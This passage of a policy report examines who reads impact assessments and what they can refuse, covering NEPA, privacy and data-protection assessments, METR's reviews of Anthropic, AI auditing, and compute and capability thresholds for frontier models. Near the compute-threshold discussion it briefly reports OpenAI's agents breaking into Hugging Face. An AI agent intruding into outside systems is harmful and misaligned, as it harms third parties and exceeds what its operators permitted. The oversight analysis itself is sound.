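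NEPA's exclusions get less outside scrutiny in one respect, because an agency does not have to tell the public each time it applies an exclusion adopted from another agency. A potential challenger may never hear of the decision. Anyone will be able to look up a registered AI system, but because of the shorter form, they will see that a company considers its recruitment tool "preparatory" without seeing why. An authority with time to examine 50 exemptions out of 5,000 will have the same problem when it chooses which ones to ask about. A brief summary of the reasons would have taken each provider a few minutes to write and made the weak cases easier to find.

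## Who reads the assessment and what they can refuse

The quality of an assessment may depend more on who reads it than on how many cases meet the threshold. Writers who expect an expert to read their assessment and delay the project if the assessment is poor have a reason to take care, even when every project needs one. The ideal test would compare two organisations with the same duty but different readers, and the US government once unintentionally created something close to this.

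### Two departments with the same duty

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy a computer system that holds information about identifiable people. Guidance from the White House budget office requires the assessment to cover the threats to privacy, the alternatives, the safeguards and the reasons for the final design. Almost every system that holds personal information meets the threshold for an assessment.

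*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares two departments that planned to put radio chips, which a scanner can read without contact, in travel documents. The State Department wanted the chips in American passports, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted them in a form that foreign visitors carry.

The State Department's assessment was a page and a half long and had seven paragraphs. It did not mention the radio chip or any risk to privacy, although officials had been discussing since at least January 2003 the risk that a stranger might read a passport without its owner noticing. They ordered tests of this in February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. DHS wrote two assessments, of eight and 33 pages, which traced where the data would go and set out each threat beside its safeguard. The DHS chip would hold only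 a number, and the traveller's details would stay in a database.

After public criticism, the State Department added encryption, a locking code and a shielded cover to the passport, and started the programme a year late. DHS abandoned its plan in 2007 because the chips could not show that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessments made this weakness much easier to find.

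They identified three differences between the departments that might explain the contrast.

| | State Department | DHS |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge of privacy | An assistant secretary with many other duties | A full-time chief privacy officer who reported directly to the secretary |
| Privacy staff | Civil servants, some very experienced, with less authority | Lawyers, technologists and other specialists, some of them placed inside the units that ran programmes |
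| Outside scrutiny | Nothing comparable | An advisory committee of privacy and security experts, and meetings with campaign groups |

The usual outside readers put little pressure on either department. Nobody had ever challenged a privacy impact assessment in court, and the budget office had left privacy to an analyst with limited authority. The DHS privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, made up for this by finding other readers. She helped set up the advisory committee and stopped both her department and the White House from editing the assessments.

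The threshold can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both departments, but it could still have lowered the quality of the work at both. With only two cases, many other explanations are possible. DHS was a new department without settled habits. The budget office's guidance let agencies choose whether to assess systems that hold data about foreigners, so DHS may have done voluntarily what the State Department was ordered to do. Bamberger and Mulligan relied partly on an interview with Kelly, and they called their lessons tentative.

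The campaign group CDT (2008) told a Senate committee that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, while those at agencies such as DHS were 25 to 35. Length is a weak sign of quality, but an agency can hardly cover threats, alternatives and safeguards in a single page.

In the government's own count for 2006, 76% of the DHS systems that needed an assessment had no complete and current one, the worst figure among the agencies that Bamberger and Mulligan listed. The State Department reported that it had assessments for 151% of its systems, so these counts are not very reliable. But if the DHS figure is roughly right, an expert office produced careful work on a prominent programme while most of the department's systems went without. We would expect this if good reviewers improve the documents they have time for but a broad duty gives them too many. The problem apparently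 lasted, since EPIC's *APA Comments* still lists DHS among the agencies that fail to carry out the duty. EPIC is a privacy group that has repeatedly tried to force agencies to write these assessments.

### The Dutch government as a customer

A customer can be a more forceful reader than a privacy officer, because a customer can refuse to buy. In 2018 the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security hired the consultancy Privacy Company to write a DPIA of Microsoft Office, which ran on about 300,000 government computers. The consultants examined the data that the software sent to Microsoft rather than relying on the company's description of it. They found that Microsoft was collecting information about how individuals used Word, Outlook and other programs, without telling them or offering any way to turn the collection off. They identified eight high risks.

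The ministry then negotiated with Microsoft on behalf of all the government bodies that used the software. Microsoft added settings that limit the data it collects, published more about what the data contains, and accepted a contract that restricts how it may use the data. By July 2019, a follow-up DPIA had found that these changes dealt with the eight high risks in the desktop programs, although some of the online and mobile versions still had problems. Microsoft later offered similar contract terms to its business customers worldwide.

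Google's office software went through much the same process. One of the main problems was that Google claimed the right to decide what to do with much of the data on how people used the software. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority advised the government and schools against using the product unless Google resolved the remaining high risks. Google agreed to do so that July, before the new school year.

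These DPIAs changed the products, which no one has shown for most of the documents the EDPS collected. A dentist with five computers could have paid for an equally good DPIA of Office and found the same eight risks, but would still have had to accept Microsoft's standard contract or use other software. The ministry could insist on changes because it spoke for a large customer and other governments might have followed if it had dropped Microsoft. It was also legally responsible for how it handled its employees' data, so it had its own reason to worry about the findings.

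The ministry's threat had limits, since moving hundreds of thousands of civil servants to other software would have been slow and expensive. Microsoft and Google may have changed some practices anyway, because the GDPR had just exposed them to large fines. And the Dutch chose these products because so many people used them, so the results don't show what an average DPIA can achieve. They do suggest that one expert DPIA of a common product can save effort by serving thousands of organisations, much as a programmatic review under NEPA can serve many solar power stations.

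### Why controllers seldom consult the regulator

Article 36 of the GDPR requires organisations to consult the data protection authority when a DPIA shows that a high risk would remain. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or up to 14 weeks if the case is complex, and it can forbid the processing.

Controllers rarely use this procedure. EU institutions seldom consulted the EDPS. Good figures for the whole EU are hard to find, but there is little reason to think private companies are more willing to consult regulators. The Dutch consultation about Google was unusual because the customers had found risks they could not fix themselves, and a warning from the regulator helped them in the negotiations.

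Most controllers have an incentive to avoid a high rating. Suppose a company rates the risk that remains after its safeguards from 1 to 5, and treats 4 and 5 as high. If it enters a 4, it has to wait at least several weeks for a regulator who might say no, whereas with a 3 it can start the next day. The same person usually influences both the rating and the launch date, and a 3 is seldom obviously wrong. A regulator might find the mistake years later, but the processing will have been running all that time.

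Article 36 is therefore a second threshold, and almost no DPIAs seem to meet it. This keeps the authority from receiving more documents than it can read, but it also lets controllers decide which DPIAs the authority sees, and the most careless controllers are the least likely to report a high risk. The authority could partly correct this by also reading a random sample of the DPIAs that controllers didn't send it. If one in 200 controllers had to hand over its latest DPIA each year, the authority would have a manageable number to read, and every controller would have some reason to expect its DPIA to be read.

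### Public comments and the courts under NEPA

Under NEPA, many more people can read the assessment. Anyone can comment on a draft impact statement, and agencies have to respond. Stava and colleagues reported in 2025 that comments led to substantive changes in a majority of the cases they examined. Commenters can't stop a project, but they can point out a spring missing from the agency's map, and until recently they could credibly threaten to sue if the agency ignored them.

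Bamberger and Mulligan considered the threat of refusal essential to making the privacy assessments worth reading. Congress had roughly modelled the assessments on NEPA, which started out with the same weakness because it put no one in charge of enforcement. Many agencies resisted NEPA at first. Bamberger and Mulligan write that agencies began to take the environment seriously once the Council on Environmental Quality issued detailed guidelines and courts halted projects with inadequate environmental impact statements, and they cite agency employees who gave the same explanation.

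The Supreme Court has since made refusal less likely. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court ruled that the Board had written too little about the drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail a statement needs, and ruled that the Board did not have to study the effects of separate projects. It added that a flaw in a statement does not automatically justify cancelling the approval.

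The Court partly agreed with Karkkainen, blaming aggressive judicial review for making agencies write ever longer statements to protect themselves. If that is right, judicial deference should reduce padding, because an agency that trusts the courts to accept a reasonable choice can leave out a topic that may not be needed. Length gave little protection under the old approach, as the 3,600 pages on the Utah railway show.

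But deference protects lazy omissions as well as sensible ones. An agency that no longer fears losing in court can drop the 200 pages nobody needed, or it can stop sending a biologist to look for the spring. Padding makes an agency look careful, so the agencies that padded most may have had the least interest in the analysis. Those agencies could well cut both the padding and the fieldwork. Agencies whose staff care about the subject, or whose neighbours complain loudly, would probably cut mainly the padding. The history Bamberger and Mulligan describe gives some support to the pessimists, though agencies have since employed environmental specialists for decades, and those specialists did not leave when the Court ruled.

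It will be hard to find out who is right. Only about 18 months passed between the ruling and the permitting law of December 2026, which weakened the courts' remedies further. The median impact statement for a clean-energy project took about twice that long, so very few agencies will have started and finished one in that time. Environmental assessments are much quicker, so they offer a better chance to separate the ruling's effects from the law's. Someone would need to check whether the assessments that became shorter left out stock text or left out surveys, measurements and real alternatives.

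### The EU's 36 reviewers

There are few assessments of frontier AI and few qualified readers. Of those readers, the EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers, request access to their models, evaluate those models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began.

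Whether 36 staff are too few depends on the number of models. If developers produced 20 models a year above the compute threshold, as in the invented example, the unit would have about 3,600 hours for each. The regulator who divided one working year among 950 flagged projects had two hours for each. By comparison, the AI Office would have plenty of time and could read every page it receives.

Reading the assessment is only a small part of the staff's job. To check a claim that a model can't help someone make a weapon, they have to design tests, run them and judge whether the results show the model's full ability. The developer knows its model far better than they do and can assign many more people to the discussion. Developers also release new versions every few months, so a thorough review may describe a model that customers have already stopped using.

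### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports and has let METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models, comment on parts of them. METR's reviews best show what an expert reader can add.

METR (2026) first examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, the report relied on a small staff survey with vague questions, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". Evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, was the main reason METR accepted the conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

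The report's overall conclusion was right, but its argument was poor. Someone who checked only whether a catastrophe followed would have found no fault with the report. Anthropic writes only a few of these reports a year, so a heavy caseload can't have caused the miscounted answer.

The August 2026 report had a more serious problem. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". It was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would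 have been more informative than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A member of the public who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" would have had no reason to suspect this.

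METR then made its own estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training and interviews with researchers, though METR did not use the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. The work took 11 weeks for one question about one company, which suggests that 36 people can do only a limited number of such reviews.

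#### What METR could publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the details might help other developers speed up. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

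Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A description of how a company doubled its pace of research would interest competitors, and faster competitors might make the world more dangerous. But a company that wanted to hide weak evidence could make the same redactions, and outsiders can't tell which motive is at work. Brinsa reported that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

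An earlier review gave Anthropic even more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions. An unused veto can still influence a review, because reviewers who want future access may soften their wording without being asked. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in November suggests that this effect was weak, at least in its case.

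METR can embarrass a company, but it can't delay a model or demand a document the company wants to withhold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. Congress has that power but would need experts to interpret the report. In frontier AI, the readers with the most detailed knowledge mostly work for different organisations from those with the most authority.

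### Outside auditors for six companies

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to add an external auditor as another reader. They signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed on dates in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, they have committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

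The auditors will start work up to a month before the standards they might use are due. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that has never tested a model.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had warned in January, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that such audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. For the leading developers, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal, with more access to private information and a review of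 the whole company as well as its models.

Several of the contributors' proposals concern the auditor's independence. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, so they want to make auditors disclose financial ties and to stop companies shopping around. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, and would gain from more demand for audits. The concern about companies paying their own auditors is still reasonable, and it also applies to some of those organisations.

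Another proposal is for governments to require audits when they buy AI systems. A ministry that did this could turn down a model because its audit was superficial, even if the voluntary accord allowed such an audit, and the developer would lose a large customer. The requirement would work best if several ministries bought together, as the Dutch did, because losing one small contract would hurt a developer less than opening its records to an auditor.

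## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

To decide which frontier models auditors or the EU's AI Office should examine, European and Californian law mainly count the arithmetic operations used to train each model. A fixed threshold is simple to write into law, but as the technology changes, it can include more and more ordinary models while missing some of the most capable ones.

### Counting operations

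A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens therefore needs roughly this many operations:

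*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure listed by the research group Epoch AI. That is almost four times the EU's threshold and well under half of California's. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count towards *N*.

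Before training starts, a developer can also estimate the total from its hardware. Suppose it has 16,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they would pass 10^25 operations after 18 days, match Llama's total after 69 days, and reach 10^26 after about six months. Regulators can also audit compute after training and compare it across companies, as Epoch AI points out in an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter.

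The rule of thumb covers only pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of all training compute, so it hardly mattered what else was counted. It matters more now, and the rules differ. The California Department of Technology quotes a definition that counts the original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The EU also counts the generation of synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from, so the same model could have a higher total under the EU's rules than under California's.

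### What happens above 10^25 and 10^26

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has exceeded or will exceed 10^25 operations. Once the presumption of systemic risk applies, the provider's evaluation must include attempts to make the model misbehave. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

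California mainly requires disclosure. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, according to the National Law Review. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets no particular standard for these documents. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks, so they could easily comply with boilerplate.

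California's definition of a frontier developer covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A startup that fine-tunes another company's model therefore does not become a frontier developer just because the original training run was large.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's. Illinois has followed with its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

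### More models above a fixed number

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median estimate of 165.

Kumar and Manning began with Epoch AI's records of notable models from 2017 to 2023. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as before. In 2023, for example, the recorded training runs used 1.35 × 10^26 operations in total. Models trained with at least a tenth as many operations as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for 90% of that. Their simulation grouped models into size bands and added randomly drawn models to each band until its share of the computing power ran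 out. They ran it 1,000 times, varying uncertain quantities such as the largest model's share of the total.

The table gives their medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. The middle two columns count all models released by the end of each year, while the last counts only that year's new models.

| Year | Above 10^25, cumulative | Above 10^26, cumulative | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
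|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A regulator's workload depends more on the number of new models than on the running total. Going by the medians, about 32 new models would cross 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The number near the frontier would barely change, so most of the growth would come from models increasingly far behind the leaders.

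Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and its ranges contained every true count. This was a fairly easy test because they had fitted the model to data that included those years, though they treated the result as considerable evidence for the forecast. The forecast also doesn't correspond exactly to the number of models the AI Act covers. For instance, it includes models sold only in China and leaves out modified versions that might count separately.

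Epoch AI's own list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and 22 more that might be. The count of 33 is about halfway between Kumar and Manning's estimate of 23 for the end of 2024 and their forecast of 45 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI searched recent releases, leaderboards and the most downloaded large models, and it counted a model and its fine-tuned variants once. The 10^25 threshold captured about 0.9% of the more than 3,700 models in Epoch AI's whole database, or 1.5% if all the uncertain cases are included. The share of all AI models must be far lower, because the database includes few small ones.

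Epoch AI considered only nine of the 33 estimates precise, because most developers don't publish enough detail. For some of the others, it inferred compute from test scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when Epoch AI tried it on models with known totals. One of those models, Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

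Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method, starting from how much companies would invest in their largest training run. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with less likely scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. The central figure of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use the same historical records, so they could share errors.

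Many of these models will be ordinary by the time they appear. Training GPT-4, one of the strongest models of early 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and the largest training runs now use far more. A company that used the same amount as GPT-4 today would still get a much better model, because training methods have improved.

### Leading models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A 10^26 threshold therefore captured fewer than half of Anthropic's releases that year, although California's law was written for models of this kind.

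Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26, though it called that figure speculative. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one commenter had estimated 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series and revised this after the disclosure. The commenter also noted that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26. If any did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California law and needs a framework, but the law does not require a transparency report for each smaller model. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but a less forthcoming company could skip them.

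Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, according to the Chinese news story *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not think the break-in met the law's reporting threshold. That threshold also depends on the kind of incident and the harm done, so a lower compute threshold alone might not have required OpenAI to report it.

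Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but a lower threshold could also burden Anthropic's smaller competitors. The investor David Sacks made this objection to a draft bill from Anthropic that also uses 10^25, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models by 2028, far fewer than Sacks's claim suggests, though they also forecast that the number will grow faster each year.

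### Algorithms and compute outside pre-training

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. If efficiency tripled every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. In the third year, the number of operations needed would fall below the EU's threshold too.

Some kinds of training also add much more ability per operation than others. OpenAI's o1 was probably based on GPT-4o, with extra training in step-by-step reasoning that likely used less than 10% as much computing as pre-training. Its score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer before answering, which is not training. Epoch AI judged that using the same computing for more pre-training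 would have made almost no difference. A law that adds the two kinds of training together counts their operations equally.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a teacher trained with 10^26 operations could produce a student trained with 3 × 10^24, below the thresholds in California and the EU. The law could still cover the teacher, but Epoch AI found that policies typically count only the student's own training compute when assessing the student.

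Developers also use a lot of compute on reward models, which grade another model's answers during training. Epoch AI points out that compute rules don't count this compute. Web access and coding tools can also make a finished model more capable without further training. Google DeepMind has an interest in how regulators count compute, since the thresholds apply to its models, but closing these gaps would not obviously favour it, because regulators would then count more operations.

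McCandlish reportedly confirmed that Anthropic's compute figure includes reinforcement learning, so omitting that stage does not explain why its models are under 10^26. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute it used for teacher models, synthetic data or reward models.

### Changing the number

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold.

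Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the aim is to examine only the leading models, the threshold has to rise with the largest training run, which has been growing about 4.6-fold a year on the trend Epoch AI extrapolates. After two years, 10^25 would become 2.1 × 10^26. If the aim is to examine every model above a certain level of ability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, 10^25 would become 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, lower than the first threshold by a factor of about 190.

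A falling threshold could cover hundreds of models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Covering that many would be justified if a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous after better ones exist. If the danger comes mainly from new abilities that nobody has had time to prepare for, the leading models deserve most of the attention.

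Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models covered by less than one might expect. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold ten times higher roughly halves the number of models covered by the end of 2028, from 165 to 81. A threshold of 10^27 reduces it to 27. Given Anthropic's disclosure, either change looks likely to exempt some leading models.

California must review its definitions every year. Its Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can change the law. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a safeguard against covering too many developers as computing gets cheaper, but the review could now just as well lead to a lower threshold. The department must favour definitions that companies can apply early and outsiders can verify.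 Companies can apply a compute threshold early, but the wrong guesses about Claude suggest that outsiders can't verify compute unless developers give them the data. The department accepted public input only until 1 June 2026, before Anthropic began to recommend 10^25.

Any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it. In the hardware example, a company could end training on day 17 and avoid the EU's presumption. Epoch AI knows of models just under 10^25, such as Meta's video generator Movie Gen, but a few examples don't show that anyone was avoiding the rules. Showing that would take a cluster of models just below the limit, as with the Forest Service's timber sales.

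### Other ways to choose models

The table compares four alternatives that could replace a fixed number or work alongside it.

| Approach | What it would catch | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative threshold | Models close to the largest training run | Conceal its own compute, or shift computing to activities that do not count |
| Threshold on the developer | All significant models from large companies, including efficient ones | Move the work to a separate company or delay revenue |
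| Rebuttable presumption | Models above the number, unless the provider shows they are safe enough | Choose tests on which the model looks weak |
| Ability or number of users | Capable or popular models, whatever their compute | Hold back on tests, or sell through a reseller |

#### Relative thresholds

Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could identify the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, which makes staffing much easier to plan. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest model's compute would reduce that to six to eight.

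The disadvantage is that one company's decision can change everyone else's duties. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run so far, and that run used 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 10^25. If a company then completes a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and a rival's new model with 3 × 10^26 operations falls below it, although the model is no safer. Efficient models could also fall below the threshold. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. A regulator could collect the figures privately and publish only the threshold, but that would still roughly reveal the size of the largest run.

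#### Thresholds on the developer

Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as another option, partly because this avoids arguments about which computing operations belong to which model. California already partly does this with its $500 million revenue test, but the test applies only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold. A law could instead cover every significant model from any company above a certain size. This would have covered the Claude models below 10^26, and it would exempt most of the startups Sacks worries about until they grew large.

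Revenue can be a poor sign of danger, though. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product might train a very capable model while its revenue stays below $500 million. California's rule about affiliates prevents the simplest way around a revenue threshold, which is to put a model into a subsidiary with no revenue. A threshold based on total spending on AI research, or on computing of every kind, would be harder to avoid. It would include spending on teacher models, synthetic data and reward models without anyone having to assign it to a particular model. Any threshold set as a fixed sum of money also has to be updated, or growth and inflation will push more companies past it.

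#### Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 operations can argue to the Commission that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. A company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that only translates speech might have a good case. Unlike a provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption, the company has to convince the Commission. This makes abuse harder but takes up officials' time.

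That burden would grow with the number of ordinary models above 10^25. If half of the 48 new models in the 2028 forecast came with an argument for exemption, the AI Office's 36 evaluators would have to answer about one every two weeks. The procedure also only removes models from the class, so it can't add a capable model that used too little compute to qualify.

#### Ability and number of users

The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The AI Act's criteria for this decision include the model's number of parameters, training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a large reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

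The number of users indicates how far a fault could spread, but not how dangerous the model is. An office assistant that summarises meetings may have 10,000 business customers, while a model that finds security flaws may have a dozen. Models used only inside a company have no customers. Anyone can copy a model that its developer publishes for free download, so a count of registered users would miss many of the people using it.

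Capability tests, which companies already use to set thresholds in their own safety frameworks, are more direct than measuring training compute. But a model can be classified this way only if someone thinks to test it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a simpler measure in November 2026, for limits that developers would adopt voluntarily. It is the pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token that actually came next, the loss over *D* tokens is

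*L* = −(1/*D*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_D)

A model's loss, *L*, is easier to picture when converted to perplexity, e^*L*. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would exceed a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

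Both better algorithms and more computing lower a model's loss, so a loss threshold would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold missed. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's losses, but pointed out that the measure does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore stop pre-training just before the limit and keep improving the model by other means. The measure would have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o1. Companies would also have to use the same test text, because some text is much easier to predict.

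## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

With a capability threshold, unlike a compute threshold, the developer handles almost every step. It defines the threshold, runs most of the tests, decides whether the model meets it and chooses the safeguards. Outsiders learn the result mainly from the system card, a report the developer publishes with a new model.

### From test results to a rating

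*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its members' practices, describes three methods. The easiest is to compare a new model with one the developer has already assessed. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think most attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless version of an attack with and without the model, and researchers measure how much the model helps. Developers can save the more demanding methods for models they can't clear with the easier ones.

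OpenAI relied largely on bottleneck tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. The table's figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI based the thresholds on human experts' performance.

| What the questions cover | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
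|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that comes from hands-on experience | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, so a model may score low because it declined to answer, not because it didn't know. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit on its knowledge. This adjustment matters most in the third test, where it added about 16 correct answers out of 60. If Astra knew the answers to those 16 questions as often as it did to the other 44, its true score would be about 86%, still above the threshold. With the adjustment, Astra met three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Astra met none of the thresholds on four tests for the next level, "Critical", at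 which a model could help experts develop a dangerous new threat.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September, after more testing, that Astra met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

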